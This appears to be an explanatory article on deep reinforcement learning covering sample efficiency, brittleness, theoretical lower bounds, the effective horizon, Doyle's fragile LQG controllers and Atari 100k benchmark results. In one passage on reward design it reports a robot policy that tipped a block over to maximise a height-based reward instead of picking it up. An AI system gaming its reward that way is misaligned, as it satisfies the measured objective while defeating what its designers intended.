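# Sample efficiency and robustness limits of deep reinforcement learning in practice

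## What deep reinforcement learning is and what its critics say limits it

Deep reinforcement learning (deep RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a neural network learns to choose actions by trial and error, receiving a numerical reward that depends on the outcomes. It became widely known in 2015, when the Deep Q-Network (DQN) learned to play Atari video games from the screen image, many of them as well as a person. Researchers have since applied deep RL to board games, robots and the training of language models.

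Critics object that the networks need enormous amounts of training, usually in a simulator, and often fail when conditions change. The field also still relies on Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm from 2017.

### The learning loop

The Atari game Pong illustrates most of the basic parts of reinforcement learning. Two paddles bat a ball across the screen, a miss gives the other side a point, and the first side to reach 21 wins. The agent (the program that learns) receives an observation, the picture on the screen. It picks an action, such as moving the paddle up, and gets a reward of +1 if the opponent has just missed, −1 if the agent has, and 0 otherwise. This cycle repeats until the game ends. One complete game is an episode, or rollout. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Here it is a neural network, and the agent learns by changing the network's weights.

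The Atari 2600 draws 60 frames a second. In the usual setup, each action repeats for four frames, so the agent chooses an action 15 times a second, according to *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600* (2016). The network also receives the last four images together, because a single image does not show which way a ball is moving.

Rewards in Pong come late. A good stroke earns its point only after the ball has crossed the screen, so the agent has to aim at the return, the sum of the rewards still to come. Most algorithms shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

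$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, in an example from the textbook-length overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The agent's effective horizon is then about 100 steps, or a little under seven seconds of Pong. The discounted sum of rewards that an agent maximises therefore differs slightly from the undiscounted final score that researchers report. Agents still tend to get higher final scores when they maximise the discounted sum, according to *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017).

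### How the network learns

One family of methods learns values. A value function, or critic, estimates the return to expect from a situation. DQN uses a version called Q, which gives a separate estimate for each action, and corrects it after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here *s* is the situation, *a* the action, *r* the reward, *s′* the situation that follows and α a small step size. The term in brackets is the error in the old estimate, which equals the reward plus the value of the best next action, minus what the network had predicted. If the ball slips past the paddle, the lost point first lowers the estimated value of the moment just before it, then of earlier moments, and eventually of the move that left the paddle out of place. The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q, but occasionally takes a random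 one to keep exploring.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The agent plays, and the algorithm then makes the actions that preceded high returns more likely:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\big(G_t - V(s_t)\big)\Big]$$

J is the expected return, θ the network's weights, π the probability it gives to an action, and V a critic's estimate of the return. An action becomes more likely if the return was higher than the estimate and less likely if it was lower. Subtracting the estimate helps because the return from one game is a very noisy measure of how good any single move was. Learning can still be slow, but policy gradients provably converge to a local optimum for many kinds of policy, whereas Q-learning can diverge once a network approximates the values. PPO is a policy gradient method.

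Methods also differ in how they use old experience. An on-policy method such as PPO learns only from what the current policy has just done, then discards that experience. Off-policy methods can learn from the stored experience of other policies, including earlier versions of the agent or a human demonstrator. DQN, for example, stores past experience and trains on random samples from it. Reusing experience reduces how much new experience the agent needs, which is why most attempts to learn from little data are off-policy. *Reinforcement Learning* lists both on-policy value methods and off-policy policy methods, so this distinction does not match the one between values and policy gradients.

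The methods above are all model-free. Model-based RL adds a model that predicts how the environment will behave, in this case a network that predicts the next screen and reward, and uses it to plan ahead or generate practice. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats the choice between model-free and model-based methods as the first fundamental distinction among RL algorithms, and notes that some model-based methods are given a correct model in advance instead of learning one. Model-based RL is attractive because the agent can practice on predictions without interacting with the real environment, but the predictions have to be good, which is hard to achieve for images.

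### Three costs that are easy to confuse

Sample efficiency means how little interaction with the environment an agent needs to reach a given level of performance. It is separate from how much computation and wall-clock time the training takes.

The standard Atari training run, which dates from DQN, is 200 million frames, or about 38.6 days of continuous play at 60 frames a second. A later low-data test allows 100,000 agent steps. At four frames a step, that is 400,000 frames, or one hour and 51 minutes of play, a five-hundredth of the standard run. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, gives both durations but puts the longer one at "around 38 hours", evidently a slip for days. Steps and frames are also easy to confuse, since 200 million frames are only 50 million decisions. Machado and colleagues recommend counting the skipped frames as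 training data.

Such a run takes far less than 38 days in practice because modern hardware can emulate the console much faster than real time, as *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) noted when it introduced the software that most of this research uses. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) reports 200 million frames in 11.5 hours on a desktop computer with a fast graphics card, about 80 times the speed of play, and in 52 hours on an older machine. The agent's experience is the same in both cases. When machines run in parallel, the wait is also shorter than the total computing time. A 2017 DeepMind project on simulated running used 64 workers for more than 100 hours, which comes to more than 6,400 processor-hours if each worker was one processor.

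Training on less experience does not reduce training time proportionally. *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* (2021) cut training to 10 million transitions (single steps of experience), but each run still took about 7.5 hours on one graphics card. Compared with *Beyond The Rainbow*, the elapsed time fell far less than the amount of experience, though the comparison is rough because the hardware and code differ.

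An agent on a physical machine cannot gather experience faster than real time. In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) built a robot that watches a screen through a camera and pushes a real Atari joystick. It learned at 30 frames a second for five and a half hours per run. An emulated game also pauses until the agent chooses an action, while the ball on the robot's screen keeps moving. Sample inefficiency therefore mostly raises the computing bill in an emulator, but on a robot it means days of running time, wear and broken parts.

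### The complaints, as they stood in 2018

Alex Irpan, then a robotics researcher at Google Brain, criticized the field in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (2018), starting with how much experience its methods need. Rainbow, which combined several improvements to DQN, was then the best Atari agent. It passed the median human score over 57 games after about 18 million frames, or 83 hours of play, though most people pick up these games within minutes. Its closest predecessor had needed 70 million frames, and the original DQN had not reached that score after 200 million. Simulated robots still needed between 100,000 and 10 million steps even when the network received their joint positions directly, so learning from images was only part of the problem.

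The need for a simulator follows from those numbers. Irpan listed what the successes had in common, starting with near-unlimited, easily generated experience. Atari, Go and chess all had it, and most real-world problems did not. An accurate simulator also lets a program search ahead instead of using deep reinforcement learning, and off-the-shelf tree search on the Atari emulator outscored DQN. Irpan granted that the comparison was unfair, since DQN does no search, but pointed out that someone who only wants a good result need not care.

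Brittleness refers to two kinds of failure. The first occurs after training, when conditions differ from those in training. An agent that had learned a small mathematical game against a perfect opponent did worse against an imperfect one. In a laser-tag game, pairs of agents that had trained together played well, but agents from separate training runs played badly when researchers paired them, although the runs differed only in their random seed (the number that fixes the chance events in training). The usual name for such a mismatch between training and use is distribution shift, and robustness is the ability to keep performing despite it. The second kind of failure occurs during training. When Irpan trained agents on the toy task of balancing a pendulum, three of ten runs failed, although all ten used the same settings.

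Even a very small shift can reduce a policy's performance. Javed and colleagues moved policies that had learned for six hours on one joystick robot to a second robot of identical build. Performance fell on all six games they tried. In Pong, the paddle still moved towards the ball but kept narrowly missing it. Performance improved again on the two games where they let learning continue on the second robot.

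Irpan could not have made the fourth complaint, that the algorithms have hardly changed, because PPO was less than a year old when he wrote his essay. Much of the essay is about reward design. In one robot experiment, the reward depended on the height of a block's bottom face, and the policy learned to tip the block over instead of picking it up.

These figures are out of date. Castro notes that the best agents now beat the human reference score in the two-hour Atari test. Irpan expected progress and advised readers to ask again in a few years. Two years later, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works - Now What?*, Tessler replied that new methods had tackled most of these problems and that agents now consistently found good solutions, at least in continuous control, the simulated-robot tasks that the reply focuses on. Tessler also found that TD3, an older and simple algorithm, could match newer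 and more complex ones after some tuning, and so questioned how much of the apparent progress came from the algorithms.

Part of the disagreement between the two essays is over what "works" means. For Tessler, deep reinforcement learning works if it trains reliably, which Tessler credits partly to extreme parallelism. Parallelism shortens training time but doesn't reduce the amount of experience needed, so this argument answers the complaint about failed runs better than the complaint about 83 hours of play.

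### Learning from nothing and adapting a pretrained model

The networks discussed so far start with random weights. At the start of Pong, such a network has no concept of a ball, a paddle or an opponent. It moves at random until a lucky return scores a point, and it must learn both to see and to play from the same sparse rewards. A person already knows that moving objects keep moving and that a paddle is for hitting, so comparing the network's 83 hours with a person's few minutes leaves out the person's years of prior experience.

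Reinforcement learning can also start from a pretrained network. Pretraining means training a model to predict large bodies of existing data, such as text, before it receives any reward. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the resulting base model. Irpan listed this approach among the hopeful directions and described it as starting from "a reasonable prior, instead of a random one", citing the first AlphaGo, which learned from examples before it learned from reward. The Gradient's *Reinforcement learning's foundational flaw* makes the same point more critically. It calls "pure RL" fundamentally flawed and looks to prior knowledge and instruction for a remedy.

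Sample efficiency means something different for a pretrained model than for an agent that starts with random weights. If a pretrained model masters a task after a thousand attempts, that count excludes the pretraining data. The model started closer to the goal, so the reinforcement-learning algorithm itself may be no more efficient than before. Anyone who has to pay for each attempt will care only about the thousand. But the result isn't evidence that an agent with random weights could learn as fast, nor is the slowness of Atari agents evidence that a pretrained model must be slow.

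### What different kinds of evidence can show

A theorem can establish the minimum experience any algorithm needs in the worst case, but practical tasks such as Pong may look nothing like that case. Benchmarks let researchers count experience exactly under fixed rules, but small choices in those rules matter a good deal. Castro shows that DQN and Rainbow can change rank depending on which games are averaged, and that popular software packages differ on whether losing a life ends an episode, which can greatly affect scores. An algorithm's lead on one benchmark is therefore modest evidence that it will do better elsewhere.

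Researchers compare how fast people and machines learn by giving both the same unfamiliar game, and they can disguise the game to estimate how much of people's speed comes from earlier knowledge. Stress tests measure robustness directly by changing the conditions after training or introducing a hostile opponent. Ablations are useful for examining the complaint about PPO because they remove one component of an algorithm at a time and measure how much performance is lost.

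Experiments on robots and live services test all of these limits at once, but each step costs money and few outsiders can repeat them. The published record probably makes the method look better than it is because, as Irpan observed, it is much easier to write a story around a positive result than a negative one. Most of the evidence on reinforcement learning from a pretrained start comes from language models, which provide almost no evidence on learning from random weights.

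## What theory says about how much experience an agent needs

Learning theorists ask how many samples, or steps of experience, an agent needs before its policy is close to the best possible. An upper bound is a number of samples that is enough for some algorithm on every task of a given kind. A lower bound is a number that every algorithm needs on at least one such task.

### Learning a table

The easiest agent to analyse has no neural network. It keeps a table with one entry for each pair of a state (a complete description of the situation) and an action, and the entry holds the estimated Q value of that action. Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, proved that the number of samples T such an agent needs grows as

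$$T \sim \frac{N}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{N}{\delta}$$

Here N is the number of state-action pairs, γ the discount factor, ε the largest error allowed in any entry, and δ the accepted probability of failure. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. A simple model-based method achieves this rate by sampling every pair equally often, counting where each one leads, and computing the values from those frequencies. The matching lower bound means no other algorithm can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

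The number of samples needed grows in proportion to N because each state-action pair may behave differently, so experience with one provides no information about another. It grows with the inverse square of the error because averaging noisy outcomes reduces the error only with the square root of their number, so halving the error takes four times the data. It also grows with the cube of the discount horizon, 1/(1 − γ), so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the samples needed by 1,000.

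The cube arises because a long horizon makes the return larger and lets errors in the estimated model build up from step to step. Earlier analyses assumed the largest possible error at every step and arrived at a fourth power. Azar and colleagues instead tracked the variance of the return and showed that the errors cannot all be at their maximum at once.

For a table of 1,000 entries with γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.5, the main factors alone come to four billion samples. This is partly because the accuracy requirement is strict. Returns can reach 100, so an error of 0.5 is half a percent of that range. However, the setting is easier than the one an ordinary agent faces, because it assumes a generative model, a simulator that the learner can set to any state. An ordinary agent has to reach a state before it can learn about it.

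A table with an entry for every state is impractical for images. A ten-by-ten black-and-white image has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰. Most would never occur in a game, but even the states that do occur are too many. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, enumerated every reachable state in shortened versions of common test environments. Some environments had tens of millions of states, although no episode lasted more than 200 steps.

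### One rewarded sequence

Suppose an episode consists of 20 choices between left and right, and the agent receives a reward of 1 only if all 20 are correct. At the usual Atari pace, the episode would last 1.3 seconds. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences, so an agent that plays at random succeeds about once in a million episodes.

More systematic search hardly helps. An agent that never repeats a failed sequence still needs 524,288 episodes for an even chance of success, because each failure rules out only one sequence. Until the first success, every return is zero, so a policy-gradient method whose critic already predicts zero learns nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a general bound for deterministic tasks, where the same action in the same state always has the same result. With A actions and T steps per episode, any algorithm needs about T·Aᵀ/2 steps of experience in the worst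 case.

A better starting policy makes success far more likely. If it picks each correct action with probability 0.9, it gets the whole sequence right with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, which is once in about eight episodes. This 127,000-fold difference comes entirely from the starting policy. But the chance of success still falls quickly as tasks get longer. With 200 choices, the same 90 percent accuracy produces a fully correct sequence only once in 1.4 billion episodes.

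### Good features are not always enough

Neural networks avoid the table by describing states through features, which are numbers that let experience in one state inform the estimates for similar ones. Theorists often simplify the problem by giving the agent good features from the start and having it learn only a weighted sum of them. If d features describe the task well, one might expect the amount of data needed to depend on d and not on the number of states.

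Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that this can fail. They represented the hidden-sequence task as a tree in which every choice opens a new branch and only one final state has a reward. Each state receives a feature vector almost perpendicular to all the others. A weighted sum of these features can approximate the value of any policy to within a small error, but an agent that finds no reward at one final state learns almost nothing about the others, so it still needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with the length of the task.

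This bound applies only when the features have some error, at least of the order of √(H/d) for a task with H steps and d features. With many features that threshold is low, so features that look accurate can still be inadequate. Du and colleagues prove a further bound for features from which a simple linear rule picks the best action every time. Both bounds hold even if the agent knows in advance where every action leads, because not knowing where the reward is makes the task hard enough.

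Their paper left open whether exact features for the optimal Q values would be enough. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) showed that they are not, even with a simulator. In general, the number of simulator queries has to grow exponentially with either the number of features or the length of the task. The construction is extreme in that each state offers a very large number of actions, whereas an Atari game offers at most 18. The final reward is also random, and at the last step the best action is better than the rest by an exponentially small amount.

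Stronger assumptions make learning efficient again. If a task is deterministic and the features represent its optimal Q values exactly, an earlier algorithm by Wen and Van Roy acts suboptimally in at most d episodes. Efficient methods also exist when the features exactly represent the values of every policy, not just those of the best one. Du and colleagues also point out that an agent that can watch an expert needs only a polynomial number of examples on tasks where learning from reward takes an exponential number.

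### Why practice beats the worst case

Deep RL often succeeds on tasks where the worst-case bound on the experience needed is impractically large. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, with three actions, the bound is about 10²⁵ steps of experience, but PPO and DQN both found the best policy in fewer than 1.5 million.

Laidlaw and colleagues explain this with a quantity they call the effective horizon. It is different from the 100-step horizon that comes from the discount factor. They start from a deliberately simple algorithm, Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP). At the first step of the task, GORP tries every sequence of k actions, finishes the episode with random actions, and repeats this m times per sequence. It then fixes the first action of the sequence with the best average return and moves on to the next step. The total experience is T²Aᵏm, which can be written as T²Aᴴ with

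$$H = k + \log_A m$$

The effective horizon is the smallest H for which GORP finds the best policy at least half the time. Roughly, it measures how far ahead an agent must search before random play becomes a good enough guide.

In the hidden-sequence task, random play almost never finds the reward, so H is about as long as the task and the bound does not improve. If every correct action earns a point, H is small and barely grows with the length of the task. It stays small even if all the points arrive at the end, because the random continuations still reach them. Delaying the reward therefore does much less harm than making it depend on getting everything right. For the Freeway example, H is at most 10.2 instead of 50. The resulting bound of about 180 million steps is still more than 100 times what PPO and DQN needed, but it is far closer than 10²⁵.

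To test the idea, Laidlaw and colleagues built BRIDGE, a set of 155 deterministic environments with complete tables of their states. It has 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen collection of video games and 33 small grid worlds from MiniGrid. Many are shortened versions of the originals. In 104 of the environments, an agent plays perfectly if it always takes the action that would give the best average result if every later action were random. PPO found the best policy within five million steps in 80 of those 104 environments, but in only 15 of the other 51.

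They then compared several bounds with the experience PPO actually used:

| Basis of the prediction | Rank correlation with PPO's experience | Typical factor by which it is off | Accuracy in predicting whether PPO succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24 | 72 billion | 63% |
| Number of states and actions | 0.26 | 20 | 67% |
| Planning window (ignores later rewards) | 0.69 | 110,000 | 75% |
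| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 31 | 86% |
| DQN's measured experience | 0.77 | 2.3 | 85% |

The effective horizon ranks the environments by difficulty about as well as a run of another deep RL algorithm. The accuracies make all the bounds look somewhat better than they are, because the researchers chose the best cut-off for each one on the same environments, and because guessing that PPO always succeeds would already be right 61 percent of the time. The effective horizon predicted less well how much adding intermediate rewards speeds up learning, with a correlation of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. For DQN, the planning window did better, with a correlation of 0.70.

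Deterministic environments also leave out a large part of the problem, because an agent can solve them by memorising one sequence of actions that would be useless if the starting position changed. Laidlaw and colleagues chose them partly to avoid analysing how neural networks generalise between states, and they list this omission among the limitations of their measure.

### Starting from a pretrained model

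The effective horizon can reflect the starting policy, because GORP can finish its episodes with a pretrained policy instead of random actions. Laidlaw and colleagues started PPO from pretrained policies in 82 of their environments, some learned from human play and others carried over from similar tasks. They report that the effective horizon accurately predicted how much this changed the amount of experience PPO needed. Three of the four other bounds do not depend on the starting policy.

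A starting policy can be accurate on average and still rarely succeed. Suppose that in the hidden-sequence task it is right with probability 0.9 at 19 of the choices but with probability 0.001 at the last one. It then succeeds about once in 7,400 episodes, compared with once in eight if it were right with probability 0.9 at all 20.

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) analyses this problem for language models. A model answers a prompt with N tokens (pieces of text), each chosen from k options, and only one answer is correct. An outcome reward is 1 if the whole answer is correct and 0 otherwise. With N = 20 and k = 2, this is the hidden-sequence task.

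If the base model produces the correct answer with probability α, a variant of policy gradient can make the model reliable using a number of reward checks that grows roughly as 1/α. Learning is efficient on prompts where the model sometimes succeeds. If the base model does no better than chance, α is about 1/kᴺ for an answer of N tokens with k options each, so the number of checks grows exponentially with the answer's length.

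The likelihood quantile describes performance over all prompts. At the 5 percent level, for example, it is the value that the model's probability of a correct answer falls below on the hardest 5 percent of prompts. If that value is one in a million, cutting the average error below 5 percent requires on the order of a million reward checks, ignoring factors that depend on how clearly the correct tokens stand out.

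The base-model barrier follows from this. Pretraining on n labelled examples reduces the average error to roughly 1/n, again leaving those factors aside. In the worst case, the base model does no better than chance on the prompts it still gets wrong, so training with outcome rewards takes exponentially many checks to push the error much lower. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also prove lower bounds showing that no other reward-based algorithm or pretraining method can avoid this in general.

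A process reward shows after every token whether the answer is correct so far, so the number of checks grows with N times k instead of exponentially, as kᴺ. In the 20-choice task, the agent then needs at most 40 checks, two per choice. The base model can also be weaker, since it only needs a reasonable chance of picking the next correct token.

A small experiment showed the same pattern. After pretraining on an artificial task with 128-token answers, the model assigned the correct answer a probability below 10⁻¹² on four of 32 kinds of prompt. Training with outcome rewards left that probability near zero for all four over 4,000 steps, while training with process rewards raised their average probability.

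Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also compared Qwen3-8B, a language model post-trained for reasoning, with its base model on 500 mathematics problems. The post-trained model did better over much of the range of difficulty, but neither model produced a correct answer on the hardest share of problems. This is weaker evidence, because they drew only 64 answers per problem, and a model with a success rate of one in a thousand would usually get none of them right.

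The theorems cover a simplified model in which training adjusts only the last layer, each prompt has a single correct answer, and the process rewards are always accurate. Real problems often have many acceptable solutions, which raises α. Accurate rewards for individual steps are also hard to obtain, and Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu leave open how a system could learn them efficiently.

### Optimal controllers with no safety margin

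All of these bounds assume the agent will face the task it trained on. An older, less reassuring result from control theory covers what happens when the real system differs slightly from the model.

The linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem is one of the few control problems with an exact solution. The system responds linearly to its controls, Gaussian noise disturbs the system and the measurements, and the controller minimizes a quantity that grows with the square of deviations and effort. The optimal controller estimates the state from the noisy measurements and acts on that estimate. Engineers want such a controller to have a stability margin, meaning the system stays stable even if, say, a motor is somewhat stronger than the model assumes. When the controller can measure the state exactly, this margin is provably at least a factor of two (6 decibels).

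Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, asked which guarantees survive when the measurements are noisy. The complete abstract reads: "There are none." The proof is a single example with two state variables. Let m be the real strength of the control divided by the strength in the model, q the weight on deviations in the cost, and σ the strength of the noise that disturbs the system. The system is unstable unless

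$$m < 1 + \frac{1}{(2+\sqrt{4+q})\,(2+\sqrt{4+\sigma})}$$

A control 6 percent stronger than expected is enough to make the system unstable when q = σ = 1, and 0.1 percent is enough when both are 1,000. Other LQG controllers may be perfectly robust, but their optimality does not guarantee it. Doyle concluded that designers have to test the margin of each design.

A reinforcement-learning agent trained to the optimum on Doyle's model would arrive at the same fragile behaviour, because the optimum itself is fragile. To become robust, the agent would need a different objective or a range of training conditions, rather than more experience.

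Ben Recht, who teaches control and machine learning at Berkeley, has long used linear problems to warn about reinforcement learning. In *An Outsider's Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018), he argued that if a method behaves strangely on linear models, it will also behave strangely on complicated ones. In the lecture post *Maximum Principles* (2026), he described the usual recipe in AI classes as writing down a model and a goal, then running PPO. A week later, in *At least it's an ethos?* (2026), he used Doyle's example to argue against treating that recipe as a foundation for engineering.

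Recht also objects that exact solutions are infeasible to compute over long horizons. With uncertain measurements, the general problem is PSPACE-complete (believed to be even harder than NP-complete problems) or even undecidable. He argues that even if a particular task is easier than the general problem, nobody can be sure what the algorithm is optimising. He accepts that designers can include robustness in the objective, though this takes more computation and adds complexity. In his view, real robustness comes from engineering expertise and years of simulation and pilot programs.

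Doyle's example shows that fragile optima exist, but not how common they are. It is a good argument against trusting a policy merely because it scores well on its objective, and a weaker one for predicting that trained policies will fail.

### From worst cases to real tasks

A particular task may also need less experience than the lower bounds suggest, because each bound concerns only the hardest task in a family. The hidden-sequence bound assumes that the reward is equally likely to be at the end of any branch of the tree. Games, by contrast, usually award points along the way, and their designers intended people to be able to learn them.

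More precise mathematics does not close this gap. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) determines, up to constant factors, how many samples are needed to learn a table with a type of generative model, and describes the setting as "highly idealized". Such a result cannot predict how many frames a neural network needs to learn Pong, because that depends on how well the network generalises from one screen to the next.

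Even the effective horizon is of little use for planning a training run, because calculating it requires a complete table of the environment, and building that table can take more exploration than training the agent. Building one was infeasible for full-length Atari games, so Laidlaw and colleagues ran the algorithms on seven of them instead. GORP outscored both PPO and DQN on two games and only one of them on three others.

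## Benchmark tests of learning from little experience

Researchers cannot predict from theory how many frames a neural network needs to learn a particular game, so they measure it. The standard test is Atari 100k. For each of 26 games, an agent starts with new random weights and plays for 100,000 steps (400,000 frames, or roughly two hours), after which researchers record how well it plays. A professional games tester practised for about the same time before setting the human reference scores (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023, *Bigger, Better, Faster*).

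### How the scoring works

Points in different games are not comparable. The tester averaged 14.6 in Pong and about 42,055 in Seaquest. Researchers therefore convert each result to a human-normalised score:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

The normalized score is 0 for random play and 1 for the tester. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists average Breakout scores of 1.7 points for random play and 30.5 for the tester. An agent that averages 16.1 points, halfway between the two, therefore gets a normalized score of 0.5.

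A few games can distort the mean of these scores. One of the best agents averages about 342 points in Breakout, a normalised score of 11.8. This adds 0.45 to its mean over 26 games. Most researchers now prefer the interquartile mean (IQM). They pool the scores of the runs from all games, discard the highest and lowest quarters, and average the rest. The IQM is less sensitive to outliers than the mean and uses more of the results than the median.

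The IQM also hides failures, because it discards the lowest quarter of scores. An agent can have an IQM above 1 and still play several games very badly. In Private Eye, the tester averaged 69,571 points, while the agent that did so well at Breakout averaged 33, about the same as random play.

The choice of games also makes the test easier. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, describe the 26 games as not requiring advanced exploration or memory. The set excludes Montezuma's Revenge, which is known for its rare rewards. Work on harder games still uses far more experience. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) trains agents on a "challenging set" for the standard 200 million frames per game.

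### Replaying stored experience

The simplest way to learn more from the same experience is to train on it more often. The replay ratio is the number of network updates per step of play. DQN has a replay ratio of 0.25, so it would make 25,000 updates during the test. Schwarzer and colleagues' agent, Bigger, Better, Faster (BBF), uses a ratio of 8 and makes about 800,000.

More replay considerably improved even older agents. The first strong result on the test came from SimPLe, a model-based method with a median score of 0.144. Two other groups then argued that its learned model was unnecessary because a well-tuned Rainbow could do about as well (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021, *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*). *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) puts the gain from retuning Rainbow at more than tenfold and attributes it to more frequent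 updates. One version used 32 times as much computation per sample.

### Loss of plasticity

In the first few minutes of play, the agent has little stored experience, and heavy replay of it makes the network overfit. The network then learns poorly from later experience, an effect called primacy bias.

Primacy bias is one form of loss of plasticity, a gradual decline in a network's ability to learn anything new. This is a particular problem in reinforcement learning because, as the policy improves, the agent reaches new situations and the values it has to predict change. Some neurons may become dormant, meaning they stop responding to any input. In *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found another sign of lost plasticity, which is that a few weights in a layer can grow much larger than the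 rest. This imbalance was greater at higher replay ratios.

The usual remedy is to reset part of the network. Every 40,000 updates, BBF replaces its final layers with random ones and moves the weights of its image-processing layers halfway towards random values. It keeps the stored experience, so the network relearns from everything the agent has seen, with less bias towards the first few minutes. At a replay ratio of 8, BBF makes about 20 of these resets per run.

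BBF also changes two settings during the first 10,000 updates after each reset. Its value targets initially add up the actual rewards from ten steps, plus the network's estimate of later rewards, and the number of steps gradually falls to three. Longer sums spread information about rewards faster but make the final values less accurate. The discount factor rises from 0.97 to 0.997, which extends the effective horizon from about 33 steps to 333.

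Schwarzer and colleagues found that resets were important and that BBF's overall score kept rising as the replay ratio increased. Chen and colleagues got more mixed results with their own method on four games. Resets clearly helped only in Alien, and they suggest that resets can also destroy useful structure. A replay ratio of 8 helped in Bank Heist but was too high for some of the other games. The best replay ratio therefore seems to depend on the game, which makes it hard to choose when experience is limited to two hours and trial runs aren't possible.

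### Learning to predict what comes next

The next screen contains far more information than the reward, which is a single number and often zero. Self-Predictive Representations (SPR), a method that BBF incorporates, therefore trains the network to predict its own internal description of future screens. In Pong, for example, the network can learn how the ball moves before the agent has scored a point. BBF's score dropped substantially when Schwarzer and colleagues removed this objective. They note that an earlier study found no benefit from such training on images, so the gain may depend on the rest of the agent.

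A world model uses predictions more directly, as a substitute for the game. SimPLe predicts future frames and rewards and trains a PPO policy on the simulated play. The later Dreamer agents train the policy on predicted compressed descriptions of each screen, without generating images. DreamerV3 (2023) works in many kinds of environment with the same settings.

World models can lose important details when they compress what is on the screen. In *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers*, Burchi and Timofte (2025) found that DreamerV3's world model failed to reproduce diamonds and skeletons' arrows in Crafter, a survival game that requires memory and attention to small objects. Their own agent, EMERALD, uses a representation that preserves the screen's layout and a transformer that retains information over time. It was the first agent to beat human experts on Crafter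 within ten million steps. That is 100 times the Atari 100k limit, so the result is good evidence that world models can handle tasks that require memory, but not that they can learn to do so from two hours of play.

DIAMOND, another recent method, generates sharper images with a diffusion model. It outperformed DreamerV3 on Atari 100k, but its developers reported poor early results on Crafter because the model had no effective memory.

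### Searching inside a learned model

An agent can also use a learned model to plan each move. EfficientZero, which Ye and colleagues introduced, does this with tree search. Before acting, it simulates various sequences of actions in its model and spends more simulations on the promising ones. The policy network then learns to imitate the choices that the search favoured. EfficientZero is based on MuZero, an earlier agent that did poorly with little data, and makes three changes to it:

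- **Training the model:** MuZero's model learns only from rewards, values and search results. EfficientZero also compares each predicted state with the one that actually follows, much as SPR does.
- **Predicting total reward:** If a Pong paddle stays still, the agent will clearly lose a point, but the exact frame is hard to predict. EfficientZero predicts the total reward over several steps, so small errors in timing matter less.
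- **Updating old experience:** Stored rewards reflect the decisions of an older, weaker policy. EfficientZero uses its current model to correct the values it learns from them.

In 2021, EfficientZero became the first agent to exceed the human reference on Atari 100k, with a mean human-normalized score of 1.943 and a median of 1.090. DQN had reached a mean of 2.20 and a median of 0.96 with 500 times as much experience.

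Tree search works well when there are few possible actions, as on a joystick, but a robot joint can move by any amount. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) therefore searches over a sample of actions. Some come from the current policy and others from a broader version of it, so the search also considers unusual moves. It also estimates the value of old situations by running new searches from them. EfficientZero V2 outperformed DreamerV3 on 50 of 66 tasks across Atari and simulated control, with between 50,000 and 200,000 steps of experience.

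### Scores in 2026

The results for EfficientZero, BBF and DreamerV3 are now three to five years old, but scores have risen little since. Chen and colleagues report the following figures:

| Agent | Mean | Median | IQM | Games above the human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS (2022) | 1.046 | 0.289 | 0.501 | 9 |
| DreamerV3 (2023) | 1.120 | 0.466 | 0.490 | 9 |
| DIAMOND (2024) | 1.459 | 0.373 | 0.641 | 11 |
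| BBF (2023) | 2.247 | 0.917 | 1.045 | 12 |
| Chen and colleagues (2026) | 1.799 | 1.045 | 1.070 | 14 |

The new method has the highest IQM of the 12 compared, but its lead over BBF is only 0.025, and BBF has a higher mean. The comparison omits both versions of EfficientZero. The original EfficientZero's published mean and median are slightly higher than the new method's, so the new method is not clearly the best overall.

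Even the best agents in the table score lower than the tester on almost half of the games. An IQM above 1 therefore means that an agent does well on a typical game, and it is misleading to call its performance on the whole set "human-level".

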